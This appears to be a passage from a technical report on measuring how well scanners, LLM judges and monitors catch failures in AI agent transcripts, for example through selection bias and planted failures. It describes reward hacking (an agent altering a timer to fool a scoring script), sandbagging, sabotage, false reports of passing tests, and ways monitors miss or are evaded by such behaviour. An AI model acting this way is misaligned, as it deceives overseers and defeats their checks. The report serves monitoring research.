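Suppose a developer tests 20 scanners on 12 known failures and chooses the one that catches the most. If each scanner independently has a 70% chance of catching each failure, the chance that at least one catches all 12 is 24%. With only 5 known failures, the chance of at least one perfect score is 97%. In either case, the developer would then choose a scanner with a perfect score that misses 30% of failures. Applying the exact one-sided 95% confidence limit to 12 out of 12 would lead the developer to claim falsely that recall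 is at least 78%. On average, the best of the 20 scanners catches 11.1 of the 12 failures, a measured recall of 92%.

This effect is called the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026) measured it in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* by having Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving maths problems. In each round, the program kept the best rewrite if it scored higher than the current version on a small selection set, and the researchers checked its accuracy on 600 other items. The final selection score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on the other items when the selection set had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. Established prompt optimisers also overstated their improvement when validated on 16 items, by up to 26 points for GEPA and 7 points for MIPROv2. These are accuracy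 scores on ordinary tasks, but recall on 12 failures is also an average over a few cases, so the same bias applies.

Real candidates are not independent. Two rubrics for the same judge model tend to miss the same failures, for example because the model loses track of long transcripts whatever the rubric. Hu and Tang found that rewrites of one prompt resembled one another more than they resembled the original. If all 20 candidates made identical errors, the chance of a perfect score would be 1.4%, the same as when testing one. With real candidates, it would usually be between 1.4% and 24%. However, candidates that share errors also give the developer less to choose from, since even the best one misses any form of the failure that they all miss.

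Some candidates really are better than others, so part of the winner's lead may be genuine. If luck affects each score independently, the expected genuine share is

s² / (s² + e²)

where s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true recalls and e is the standard error of each measured recall. With 12 failures and a true recall of about 70%, e is 13 percentage points. If s is 5 points, the genuine share is about one eighth, so a candidate that scores 20 points above the average is probably only 2.5 points better. In Hu and Tang's experiments with 16 items, the winner's real lead over the average candidate was between 1% and 51% of the measured one.

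The earlier comparison between a judge with a detailed rubric, which caught 7 of 8 design failures, and a classifier, which caught 5, is similarly weak evidence. Both scanners saw the same failures, so only the failures that one caught and the other missed can show which is better. At best for the judge, it caught two that the classifier missed, and the classifier caught none that the judge missed. If the scanners were equally good, each of those two failures would be as likely to be caught by the classifier alone as by the judge alone, so the judge would be the one to catch both a quarter of the time. For this probability to fall below 5%, the judge would have to catch at least five failures that the classifier missed, and miss none that the classifier caught. The developer can still choose the judge, since it is more likely to be the better scanner.

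### The cost of correcting for selection

A developer can deal with the winner's curse by testing the chosen scanner on held-out failures, correcting the limit for the number of candidates, or trying fewer candidates. Each option has a drawback when there are only 12 failures.

The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of candidates. For 20 candidates, the limit for 12 out of 12 becomes (0.05 / 20)^(1/12), or 61%. The developer would need 24 known failures, all caught, to get back to 78%. This is how the options compare:

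| Procedure | Lower limit if the chosen scanner catches every test failure |
|---|---|
| One scanner fixed in advance, tested on all 12 | 78% |
| Best of 3 candidates on all 12, corrected | 71% |
| Best of 20 candidates on all 12, corrected | 61% |
| Scanner chosen on 8 failures, tested on the other 4 | 47% |
| Two finalists chosen on 8 failures, best on the other 4, corrected | 40% |

Dividing by the number of candidates is valid even if they are correlated, but it is then stricter than necessary. *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance* (Rink and Brannath, 2022) offers a more precise correction. The method repeatedly draws new samples from the test cases to measure how the candidates' scores vary together, so a candidate that nearly duplicates another adds little to the correction. It fails if the chosen scanner is right on every case, because every new sample then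 gives that scanner the same perfect score. Rink and Brannath suggest using a conservative alternative in that situation, such as the Clopper–Pearson limit.

In the table, correcting for 20 candidates gives a better limit than holding out 4 failures, but the correction only covers a choice among scanners that were finished before anyone tested them on these failures. If someone writes a rubric after reading the 12 cases, there is no meaningful number of candidates to correct for, because different cases would have led to a different rubric. A developer can therefore use all 12 cases with the correction if they wrote the candidates from a policy document without looking at the cases. If they learned what the failure looks like from the known cases, they need held-out failures.

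Testing two finalists on the held-out failures lowers the limit from 47% to 40%, but gives a second chance to pick the better scanner. *A multiple testing framework for diagnostic accuracy studies with co-primary endpoints* (2019) cites earlier work by Westphal and Brannath, who found that testing every model close to the best validation score produced better final models on average and made the final test more likely to confirm a good one. With 4 held-out failures, the gain is doubtful because a test that small can rarely separate two good scanners.

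Trying fewer candidates reduces selection bias without requiring more known failures. If the developer tries 3 independent candidates, each with a true recall of 70%, the chance that at least one catches all 12 failures is only 4%. *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (2023) warns that the bias is likely to compound when people make a series of choices on the same data. Rewriting a rubric ten times and keeping each version that catches one more failure is such a series.

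Hu and Tang also tested stricter rules for accepting a rewrite, including choosing it on half of the selection set and confirming it on the other half. Over whole runs, none did better than keeping whichever prompt scored higher. Scoring the first and last prompts on 64 items not used in selection removed the average bias, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

### Prompt sweeps and longer optimisation

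A few candidate prompts may be enough anyway. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of finding a prompt to spot agents that secretly pursued a harmful goal. One was a simple sweep, which tried 15 prompts and kept the best, and the other was longer optimisation. They chose prompts on two sets of 1,000 artificial transcripts, half of them failures, and tested the chosen prompts on 7,500 transcripts of agents working in real software environments. They scored the prompts with a version of AUROC that counts only false positive rates below 20%, scaled so that a perfect scanner scores 1 and a random one 0.1.

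The best prompts from the sweep scored about 0.85 and 0.87 on the test transcripts. The researchers then tried to improve on these results by rewriting prompts by hand for up to three rounds, and by running GEPA and MIPROv2. This longer optimisation mostly brought no significant improvement or made the results worse, except that rewriting by hand produced a significant gain on one of the two artificial sets. Rewriting also helped when it started from a minimal prompt that just asked for a suspicion score, but not when it started from the best prompt in the sweep.

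Storf and colleagues attribute the poor results to overfitting. As optimisation went on, the prompts relied more on quirks of the artificial transcripts. One prompt from GEPA listed 13 warning signs and had separate rules for content moderation, resource allocation, network security and recruitment, presumably because such scenarios appeared in the training data. They also noticed that fixing one type of error often created another, because an instruction such as "be more suspicious of deleted files" changes how the judge evaluates every transcript.

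This is one study of one kind of failure. The automatic optimisers were also at a disadvantage, because they ran on their smallest standard budget and optimised the share of correct yes-or-no verdicts instead of the measure used in the test. Even so, the result suggests that a developer with 12 failures is better off with a short search. The ranking of candidate prompts settled only at about 1,000 labelled transcripts, so 12 failures are far too few to rank 15 good prompts reliably, let alone guide a long series of revisions.

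### Several failures from one incident

The exact limit assumes that catching one failure doesn't make the scanner more likely to catch the next. Failures from the same incident usually violate this assumption. If an agent makes the same false claim in four attempts at one task, the scanner will probably catch all four or miss all four, depending on whether it recognises the claim.

The 12 known failures in the example come from only six incidents. If the scanner always catches either all or none of an incident's failures, catching 12 out of 12 is only as informative as catching 6 out of 6, and the lower limit falls from 78% to 61%. The 4 held-out failures come from two incidents, so under the same assumption, catching all 4 gives a lower limit of 22%, compared with 47% if they came from four separate incidents.

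The truth is usually between these extremes. For groups of equal size, survey statisticians use an approximate formula for the number of independent cases that would carry the same information:

effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, from 0 for independent cases to 1 for identical ones. For example, agents in the hacking evaluation that Dubois and colleagues describe attempted 40 exercises ten times each. If ρ were 0.5 for a scanner's results, the 400 transcripts would provide about as much information as 73 independent ones.

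A dozen cases are too few to estimate ρ well. Bowyer and colleagues address this with a Bayesian model in which recall varies between groups by an unknown amount. In their simulations of grouped data, it was the only method whose intervals were reliable at every sample size. With their priors and 12 caught failures from the six incidents, the model gives a 95% probability that recall is above about 70%. The lower bound was 79% when the 12 failures were treated as independent.

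Failures from the same incident are not independent cases, even with leave-one-incident-out testing. In the earlier example, the scanners caught 9 of 12 failures, which would give a lower limit of 47% on the catch rate if the failures were independent. They caught every failure in 4 of the 6 incidents, which gives a lower limit of 27% on the share of incidents caught in full. Both limits are approximate because each round tests a slightly different scanner.

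Failures from a single model can also form a group. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used Youden's J to compare how well one judge, Mistral Large, graded two models' answers to biology questions. J is the judge's accuracy on correct answers plus its accuracy on wrong ones, minus 1, so a judge that guesses scores 0. Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on those from Gemma 3 12B. If all 12 known failures came from one model, catching all of them would be little evidence of the scanner's recall on another model's transcripts.

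### How many labelled failures practitioners recommend

Practical guides recommend many more than 12 failures. Husain and Shankar (2026), in *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, advise teams to label 100 to 200 examples for each type of failure they want an LLM judge to detect. Of these, 10% to 20% can go into the judge's prompt, and the rest are split equally between a development set for refining the judge and a test set for one final check. Each set should ideally contain 30 to 50 failures and 30 to 50 acceptable cases.

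A judge that catches all 30 failures in the test set has a recall of at least 90% by the exact limit, and one that catches all 50 has at least 94%. A good judge will usually miss a few, however. If it catches 90% of them, the limits are lower:

| Failures in the test set | Caught | Lower limit on recall |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 27 | 76% |
| 50 | 45 | 80% |
| 100 | 90 | 84% |

The recommended numbers are therefore enough to reject a poor judge, but not to show that a scan has found nearly every failure. A judge with a true recall of 70% has less than a 1% chance of catching 27 or more of 30 known failures. However, even catching 45 of 50 is compatible with missing one failure in five.

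Running the judge on more transcripts doesn't make up for a shortage of labelled ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive confidence intervals for the share of answers that are correct that account for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. In one of their examples, the judge recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones, and marks 30% of all answers as correct. Even with unlimited answers to judge, an interval narrower than 10 percentage points requires about 200 human-labelled examples, half correct and half wrong.

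A large labelled set can also be falsely reassuring, because only the failures in it help estimate recall. Adding 188 harmless transcripts to the 12 known failures would bring the set to 200, but the lower limit on recall after a perfect score would still be 78%. When failures are this rare, finding more by reading random transcripts would take too long, so teams rely mostly on cases from incident reports and targeted tests. These may be easier to catch than the undiscovered failures in the corpus.

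## When the known failures differ from the hidden ones

Estimating recall from known failures assumes that they resemble a random draw from all failures. But a failure becomes known because someone notices it, and what makes it easy for a person to notice often makes it easy for a scanner to flag. When this happens, the measured recall is too high. The exact limits on recall do not correct for this, because they only account for chance variation in a random draw.

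### The assumption in formal terms

Machine learning researchers call this problem learning from positive and unlabelled data. They have some confirmed cases and a large set of other examples that nobody has sorted into cases and non-cases. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, faced this problem in molecular biology. They wanted to find proteins that belonged in a specialised database but were missing from it, and nobody had a list of proteins that did not belong there.

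Applied to this report's subject, x is a transcript, y = 1 means that it is a failure, and s = 1 means that people know it is a failure. Elkan and Noto assume that

p(s = 1 | x, y = 1) = p(s = 1 | y = 1) = c

The assumption is that every failure has the same chance c of becoming known, whatever its transcript looks like. They call this "selected completely at random", and argue that without some assumption about which positive cases are labelled, nobody can learn to recognise the unlabelled ones.

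When the assumption holds, a few cases can be very informative. Elkan and Noto generated 500 positive and 1,000 negative data points and labelled a random fifth of the positive ones. Using 20 labelled points to check their classifier, they estimated that 19.3% of the positives had labels, close to the true 20%.

Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, describe what happens when the chance varies. They replace the constant c with a propensity score e(x), which here is the chance that a failure with transcript x becomes known. The average of e(x) over all failures is c. If d(x) is the chance that the scanner flags the transcript, then:

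- recall on all failures is the average of d(x)
- recall on known failures is the average of e(x) × d(x), divided by c

Subtracting one from the other gives the error:

recall on known failures − recall on all failures = Cov(e, d) / c

Cov(e, d), the covariance of the two chances, is positive if the failures most likely to become known are also the ones the scanner is most likely to flag. If failures become known for reasons unrelated to the scanner, such as which server's logs an engineer happened to read, the covariance is zero and the measured recall is right on average.

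### How failures become known

The covariance is usually positive. Bekker and Davis discuss a common case in which positive examples that look more like negative ones are less likely to be labeled, just as diseases with fewer symptoms are harder to diagnose. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, likewise warn that people may label some cases because they are easier to obtain or more obviously positive.

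The simplest difference is that known failures can be more conspicuous than hidden ones. To find agents that had cheated on its tests, METR looked for anomalous scores and searched for words such as "cheating", "exploit" and "hack". An agent that cheated but got an ordinary score and didn't use such words was less likely to be found.

Victims can only report failures they notice. The organisations that Anthropic contacted had not noticed its models' intrusions, so victims' reports would not have revealed them. Similarly, a user who can read code may spot a false claim about tests that another user would accept.

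The bias is worst when an earlier scanner found the known failures. A failure is then known only if the old scanner flagged it. If the developer tests the old scanner on these failures, it will catch all of them, even if it missed most of the failures in the corpus. A new scanner that uses the same model or a similar rubric will also score too high.

### Blatant and subtle failures

Suppose the running example has two kinds of failure. In a blatant failure, the agent says it ran the tests, but the transcript contains no test command. In a subtle one, the agent ran the tests, changed the code afterwards, and then told the user the final version had passed. The scanner catches 95% of blatant failures and 30% of subtle ones. Of the 12 known failures, 11 are blatant, but only 50 of the 100 hidden failures are.

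On average, the scanner's recall on the known failures is

(11 × 0.95 + 1 × 0.30) / 12 = 90%

but its recall on the hidden ones is

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 62.5%

The developer expects to miss about 10 failures and actually misses 37 or 38, nearly all of them subtle. The true recall depends heavily on the mix:

| Share of hidden failures that are subtle | True recall | Average number missed out of 100 |
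|---|---|---|
| 1 in 12, as in the known set | 89.6% | 10.4 |
| 30% | 75.5% | 24.5 |
| 50% | 62.5% | 37.5 |
| 70% | 49.5% | 50.5 |
| 90% | 36.5% | 63.5 |

The exact lower limit is too high two times in three here, instead of at most one time in twenty. This scanner has a 67% chance of catching at least 11 of the 12 known failures, and the developer would then report a lower limit of 66% or 78%, both above the true recall of 62.5%.

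Collecting more failures in the same way doesn't help. With 1,100 blatant failures and 100 subtle ones, the developer would measure the wrong figure, 90%, very precisely. Reporting recall separately for each kind is more useful, because the developer would then see that the evidence about subtle failures consists of one case. Even if the scanner catches it, the exact lower limit on recall for subtle failures is only 5%. To combine the two recalls into one figure, the developer also needs to know what share of the hidden failures is subtle, and can't learn that from the known failures.

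### Recall by type of fault

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured how much recall varies by type of failure in a simulated customer-support desk. A script that always follows the correct procedure handled refund requests. A program then planted faults by changing one step of a correct run and replaying it. This produced 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six types, to go with 100 clean ones. Mohammadi tested several scanners on them, including a set of eight hand-written rules and an LLM judge that had to check every step:

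| Planted fault | Recall of the rules | Recall of the step-checking judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool: the agent fetches the order again instead of the refund policy | 0% | 100% |
| Hallucinated argument: it requests the policy for an invented product code | 100% | 100% |
| Skipped check: it refunds without confirming eligibility | 100% | 100% |
| Ignored observation: it refunds an unauthorised amount | 100% | 100% |
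| Early stop: it stops before acting | 100% | 96% |
| Unsupported claim: it adds an invented promise to its reply | 0% | 18% |

The rules catch every fault of four of the six types and none of the other two, so their overall recall of 67% only reflects which faults were chosen. No rule covers the required order of tool use or the agent's final reply. If a developer's known failures were all hallucinated arguments and skipped checks, the rules would appear to have perfect recall.

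Even a single failure type can be too broad a category for measuring detection. The unsupported claims used four different sentences, and the step-checking judge caught one of them, an apology that offered a voucher, 8 times out of 8. It caught the other three only once in 42 attempts. In one of the runs it missed, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the records. The judge confirmed that each step was correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 92%.

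Researchers can also use planted faults to check whether a judge detects the fault at all. Mohammadi gave one judge only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four of the six fault types leave the reply unchanged, so the judge could not have seen those faults, yet its recall on them ranged from 34% to 76%. It flagged the clean versions of the same runs just as often. When Mohammadi ran the same prompt on newer software, the judge's recall on these types fell to between 20% and 26%.

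Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the share of clean originals that the judge flags from the share of faulty versions that it flags. For the four types, this difference was zero for the judge that read only the reply and 100 percentage points for the judge that checked every step. A smaller judge that flagged 397 of the 400 runs had a recall of 99%, but its difference was about zero.

### Natural and prompted failures in MALT

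METR's MALT dataset contains both failures that occurred naturally and failures that METR prompted a model to produce. Only 171 runs contain natural failures. Of these, 103 show reward hacking, in which an agent gets around the rules of a task, and 32 show agents giving up with plenty of resources left. The 1,505 prompted runs show sandbagging or sabotage, in which a model deliberately underperforms or spoils its own work.

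The best LLM judges METR tested on the manually reviewed runs caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging, with a false positive rate of 5%. These figures don't show whether results on prompted failures carry over to natural ones, because METR's main results don't compare natural and prompted cases of the same behaviour. METR had little success in prompting models to hack their tasks, and it found no natural examples of most kinds of sandbagging, including the most severe.

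Recall may well be lower on natural sandbagging than on the prompted cases, which METR says are often obvious. In the sandbagging runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often mentioned in its reasoning that the user had told it to sabotage the task. METR used another model to remove these mentions, but the edited reasoning still stated the intention to sabotage. Making the reasoning shorter, vaguer or partly in other languages made little difference to the results, but the judges were worse at detecting sandbagging when METR hid the reasoning from them. A model that hid its intentions or imitated a weaker model might leave nothing in the transcript for a judge to find.

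Scanners can also miss failures that are obvious to people. METR's judges failed to flag a few obvious cases of natural reward hacking that its staff had found by other means. In one run, an agent that was supposed to speed up a program instead changed the clock so that the scoring script would measure a thousandth of the real time. The agent described the change in a comment in its code. The judge, o4-mini, scored the run 0 out of 10 for suspicion and praised its legitimate improvements. The developer should therefore define "subtle" by what the scanner misses, which may not match what people find hard to see.

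### Using planted and synthetic failures

A developer with only 12 known failures may want to create a few hundred more. These planted failures have exact labels, and they can include types that people rarely notice. In the running example, a program could delete the test run from transcripts in which an agent ran the tests and reported the result. The scanner should flag the edited transcripts and pass the originals.

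Such failures can still give the scanner clues that real ones lack. After the deletion, for example, a later step might mention a test result that no longer has a source. Mohammadi found a similar problem in 75 of the planted faults, where the agent refunded the wrong amount but told the customer the right one. When a language model ran the support desk instead of the script, in all 20 refund cases its reply gave the amount it had refunded.

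The same experiment also tested whether recall on planted faults carries over to failures that weren't planted. The language model handled 60 requests, and Mohammadi's rules and a check of the outcome identified 13 failures, all early stops. The step-checking judge caught 6 of the 13 (46%), compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops (88%) in the same round of tests. In the 7 it missed, the agent looked up the order, stopped, and gave an answer that sounded like a resolution. None of the planted faults took that form. The sample is small, and 10 of the 13 failures came from one kind of request, but the drop in recall is similar to the gap in the example of blatant and subtle failures.

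Planted failures are therefore more useful for finding a scanner's weaknesses than for proving it good. If the scanner misses 40 of 50 realistic planted failures, the developer has found a weakness to work on. If it catches all 50, it may only have learned to recognise how the program plants them, just as Storf and colleagues' prompts came to rely on quirks of artificial transcripts.

The developer should therefore report recall on planted and natural failures separately. Suppose a scanner catches all 12 known failures and 188 planted ones. Pooling them as 200 equivalent cases would raise the exact lower limit on recall from 78% to 98.5%, but the higher limit would be very little evidence of how well the scanner catches the failures in the corpus. Planted failures are more useful for designing the scanner, especially for kinds of failure that the known set lacks. Using them there leaves more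 of the natural failures for the test.

### Calibrating on successful runs

Another option is to learn what normal transcripts look like and flag the ones that deviate. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested such a detector on customer-service agents. Setting up the detector requires no examples of failures, only some runs that the developer trusts because the task succeeded.

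The detector uses the model's activations, the numbers inside the network, just before each step. It computes the mean and standard deviation of every activation over the trusted runs. It then scores each step of a new run by its distance from the mean in standard deviations, and the run's score is its highest step score. To flag 10% of good runs, the developer sets the threshold so that one trusted run in ten scores above it.

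On 660 runs, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.79. Counting the steps in a run reached 0.72 on its own, and an LLM judge without access to the database scored 0.43, slightly worse than guessing. The detector needed few trusted runs. In a separate test, its AUROC was 0.84 with 21 trusted runs, stayed between 0.81 and 0.84 with as few as 5, and was 0.80 with 3. When about 30% of the supposedly trusted runs were failures, the AUROC hardly changed, probably because most steps in a failed run still look normal.

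False alarms are the main difficulty. A version that combined the activations with two other signals caught 63% of failures at a false positive rate of 10%. Naagarajan and Streif calculate that its precision would be 25% if 5% of runs failed and 6% if 1% failed. In the running example, where 0.01% of transcripts are failures, it would flag about 100,000 transcripts to find 63 failures, or about one failure per 1,600 flags. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using it to decide which runs people should review first.

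Screening based on successful runs still requires known failures. Trusted runs can set the false positive rate, but recall can only be measured on failures, and it varies by failure type here too. Most failures in these tests were agents that gave up early. The AUROC was lower for wrong answers to arithmetic problems than for these early stops, and it fell to 0.62 on runs in which no tool reported an error.

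A successful run can also contain a failure. If an agent lies about running the tests but its code works, the developer may well include the run in the trusted set. The detector then learns that such runs are normal. The detector also requires a new reference for each kind of task and access to the model's activations, which outside testers often lack.

### Searching by description

A search can start from a written description of what should not happen, rather than from known failures. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, presents such a system, Meerkat. It groups similar transcripts into clusters, and those clusters into larger ones. An AI agent then receives the description and the clusters, decides where to look, compares transcripts and scores each one.

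Meerkat can find failures that are not visible in any single transcript. For example, someone might ask a model in one conversation for a script that encrypts files and in another for a message demanding payment. Each request could be innocent, but the script and the message together make ransomware. A set of transcripts confirmed one by one is unlikely to contain such failures, and a scanner that reads one transcript at a time cannot be expected to find them.

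Stein and colleagues tested this by hiding 6 related requests among about 600 transcripts. They measured average precision, which is high when the real cases appear at the top of the scanner's ranking. A random ranking would score about 0.01. On biological misuse, an LLM judge that read each transcript separately scored close to 0, while Meerkat with the model Qwen3.5 scored 0.14. Meerkat did clearly better, but it still ranked many harmless transcripts near the top. Its advantage was smaller when single transcripts contained the evidence, as with agents that cheated on coding tasks.

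The researchers also used Meerkat on real test results. In CyBench, a set of hacking exercises, they found 16 cases of cheating among 464 successful runs, about four times the rate that earlier audits had estimated. Treating the earlier finds as a complete list would have meant greatly overestimating those audits' recall. In a test of agents working at a command line, the researchers used Meerkat to discover that the developers of the top-ranked entry had given it a file containing answers. Replacing the affected results with those of the next-best entry that used the same model lowered the top entry's pass rate from 81.8% to 71.7%, which would have put it in 14th place.

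These finds show that searching without examples can work, but they can't be used to measure Meerkat's recall, because nobody knows how many cases it missed. Its performance on hidden misuse fell as the collections grew, and the largest had only about 600 transcripts. Results also varied between attempts. On one difficult case, Meerkat ranked transcripts better than chance in 1 of 10 attempts at the lowest reasoning effort and in 5 of 10 at the highest. A single search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that there is nothing to find. People who know how Meerkat works can also evade it. When the researchers added text designed to scatter related transcripts across clusters, its average precision fell from 0.10 to 0.01.

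Clustering alone costs much less and can cover a larger corpus. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that groups every step of an agent's runs by text similarity, without having a language model read them all. A language model names each group from a small sample. Engineers can then search the text to find, for example, how often a tool error occurs or which runs include steps from a particular group. Regular reports list surprising behaviour in recent runs.

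A developer could use these groups to check how representative the known failures are. If all 12 fall into 3 of 40 groups, they provide no evidence about the scanner's recall in the other 37, and reviewers can sample transcripts from those. Dar gives no detection rates in the main report, so it is unclear how often failures stand out in this way. A false claim about tests may well be grouped with thousands of true ones because the wording is almost identical. Dar also warns that clusters built on old data can give an outdated view of new behaviour.

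### The feedback loop

Even a collection that starts out representative can become biased if the developer keeps adding what the scanner finds. In the example of blatant and subtle failures, the scanner finds 62.5 of the 100 hidden failures on average, and reviewers confirm them and add them to the original 12. If the developer then tests the same scanner on all the known failures, it catches about 98% of them because it has already caught most of them, but its recall on the corpus is still 62.5%.

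Building a new scanner reduces the problem but does not remove it. About three quarters of the finds are blatant. A second scanner with the same strengths and weaknesses, but otherwise independent errors, would catch 79% of the finds on average, still well above its true recall. If the developer chooses the next scanner for its performance on these cases, subtle failures will have little influence on the choice. The next scan will again find mainly blatant failures, and each round will seem to confirm that subtle ones are rare.

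Reusing known failures can help prevent repeats. Taxi, for example, lets a team turn each bug it has understood into an automatic check, so the same bug does not return unnoticed. But passing these checks is little evidence that a system is free of new kinds of failure.

Random samples break the loop because the scanner doesn't influence which transcripts people read. Reviewers take transcripts at random from the whole corpus, including those the scanner passed, and check them against the written definition. Every failure then has the same chance of entering the sample, as Elkan and Noto's assumption requires, although subtle failures count only if reviewers recognise them.

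Reading transcripts that seemed harmless can reveal many missed failures. MALT includes 8,229 runs that METR labeled as having no problems but that nobody had reviewed by hand. Based on the runs that people did review, METR expects about 6% of these labels to be wrong. That would be nearly 500 runs, almost three times the number of natural failures METR had confirmed.

When failures are as rare as in the running example, though, reading a random sample would use up the developer's entire review budget and yield about one failure. The developer can reduce the reading needed by sampling more heavily where hidden failures seem likely, such as among transcripts that scored just below the threshold or belong to groups with no known failures. Every transcript must still have some chance of selection, and the developer must record that chance to weight the results as Mohl and colleagues did.

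The developer should also record how each known failure was found. The developer can then leave out one source at a time, for example by designing the scanner on failures from an earlier scan and testing it on those that users reported. Much lower recall on the user-reported failures would suggest that the scanner mainly finds what earlier scanners found. Equal recall would be only mildly reassuring, because users and scanners can miss the same subtle failures.

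## False alarms and screening in stages

The number of flagged outputs a developer must read for each failure found depends on the scanner's precision, which falls as failures become rarer. Recall alone, even if known exactly, does not determine that number.

### Precision and the base rate

The flag rate is the sum of flagged failures and false alarms, so precision is the flagged failures divided by the flag rate:

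precision = recall × base rate / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

In the running example, this is 0.00009 / 0.010089, or 0.9%. The same scanner gives very different results if the failures are ten times more or less common:

| Base rate | Failures caught | False alarms | Precision | Flags per failure found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% | 12 |
| 0.01% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 112 |
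| 0.001% | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% | 1,112 |

The reviewers read about 10,000 transcripts in the two rarer cases and slightly more in the first, but the number of real failures they find varies a hundredfold across the three cases.

The formula is easier to use with odds. *Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of automated penetration testing, uses the likelihood ratio, which is recall divided by the false positive rate. Multiplying the odds that any transcript is a failure by this ratio gives the odds that a flagged transcript is a failure. Here the initial odds are 1 to 9,999 and the ratio is 90, so the odds for a flagged transcript are about 1 to 111.

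For half the flags to be real failures, the ratio would have to be 9,999. Raising recall from 90% to 100% would only increase the ratio from 90 to 100, so the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%.

Testing on the 12 known failures can't show any of this, because they include no harmless transcripts from which to measure a false positive rate, and their number is unrelated to the base rate. Adding 12 harmless transcripts to the test would make the scanner look better than it is. It would have an 89% chance of raising no false alarms on them, and its expected precision on such an evenly split set is about 99%. The random sample of 10,000 transcripts from the corpus shows the problem, since the scanner flags about 100 of them and the sample contains about one failure. Showing that a scanner's false positive rate is below 0.009% would take about 33,000 harmless transcripts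 with no false alarms.

### Screening in stages

The usual remedy is to screen in stages. A scanner that uses little compute checks every output, with its threshold set low to catch nearly all failures. An LLM judge, which uses more compute, checks the outputs the scanner flags, and people read those the judge flags. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to work by Viola and Jones in 2001 on finding objects in images, where a low-compute first layer quickly rejected most of the negative examples.

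Suppose the developer adds a judge that, on the transcripts the scanner has flagged, catches 95% of the failures and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones:

| | Failures remaining | Harmless transcripts remaining | Share that are failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After the scanner | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| After the judge | 85.5 | 200 | 30% |

The combined recall is 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%. The developer misses four or five more failures but avoids about 9,800 false alarms. Reading the remaining 285 or so transcripts takes just over a week at ten minutes each, compared with ten months without the judge. The judge would need about 11 hours to read the 10,089 flagged transcripts one at a time, at the 4 seconds per transcript that Advani measured.

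Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a staged system for blocking attempts to obtain weapons information from Claude. In one version, they set the first classifier's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of known failures from Anthropic's earlier red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They set the second classifier's threshold so that, on its own, it would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the first classifier can have more false positives because it passes flagged exchanges to the next stage instead of refusing the user's request.

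In that version, about 10% of traffic reached the second classifier. The first classifier cost a third as much to run per exchange but accounted for about 77% of the total cost, because it processed every exchange. A later version replaced it with a probe, a very cheap classifier that uses activations the model has already computed. On a month of real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the full system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges, or about 1 in 110 of those passed on. Anthropic also searched for security incidents in two stages, with Claude reviewing 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access.

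When failures are rare, almost all of the judge's cost comes from checking harmless transcripts. *StepShield* (2026) tested a rule-based scanner that sent uncertain cases to an LLM judge, one step at a time. As the share of misbehaving runs rose from 1% to 20%, the share of steps sent to the judge rose only from 25.1% to 26.9%. A developer can therefore budget for the judge before knowing how common misbehavior is.

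### Measuring the judge on flagged transcripts

The calculation for the running example requires the judge's rates on transcripts the scanner has flagged, which are harder to judge than ordinary ones. For example, a scanner looking for false claims about tests will flag harmless runs in which the agent ran the tests under an unusual name or in an earlier session, and these may confuse the judge too.

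Suppose the judge wrongly flags only 0.1% of all harmless transcripts, or about 1,000 in the corpus. If 200 of those are among the 9,999 harmless transcripts that the scanner also flags, the judge's false positive rate on that group is 2%, twenty times its overall rate. A developer who used the overall rate would expect 10 false alarms and a precision of 90%, but would get 200 and a precision of 30%.

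To measure the judge's false positive rate on the scanner's flags, people can label a random sample of those flags. In a sample of 200, about 198 would be harmless, and the judge would flag about 4 of those. That gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.5% to 5% for the false positive rate, so the final precision could be from about 14% to 60%. This estimate is rough, but it's enough to tell whether the review queue would be workable.

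Recall has the same requirement. The rule is

combined recall = scanner's recall × judge's recall on the failures that the scanner flags

If 95% is instead the judge's recall on all 100 failures, the combined recall is between 85% and 90%. It is 90% if the judge misses only failures that the scanner also misses, and 85% if the two never miss the same one. The safest approach is to run the held-out failures through both stages and count how many both flag. If the scanner catches 11 of 12 and the judge confirms 10 of those 11, the measured combined recall is 10 of 12. The exact lower limit on combined recall is then 56%, as long as nobody used those 12 failures to design or choose either stage.

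### Setting the threshold by budget or by cost

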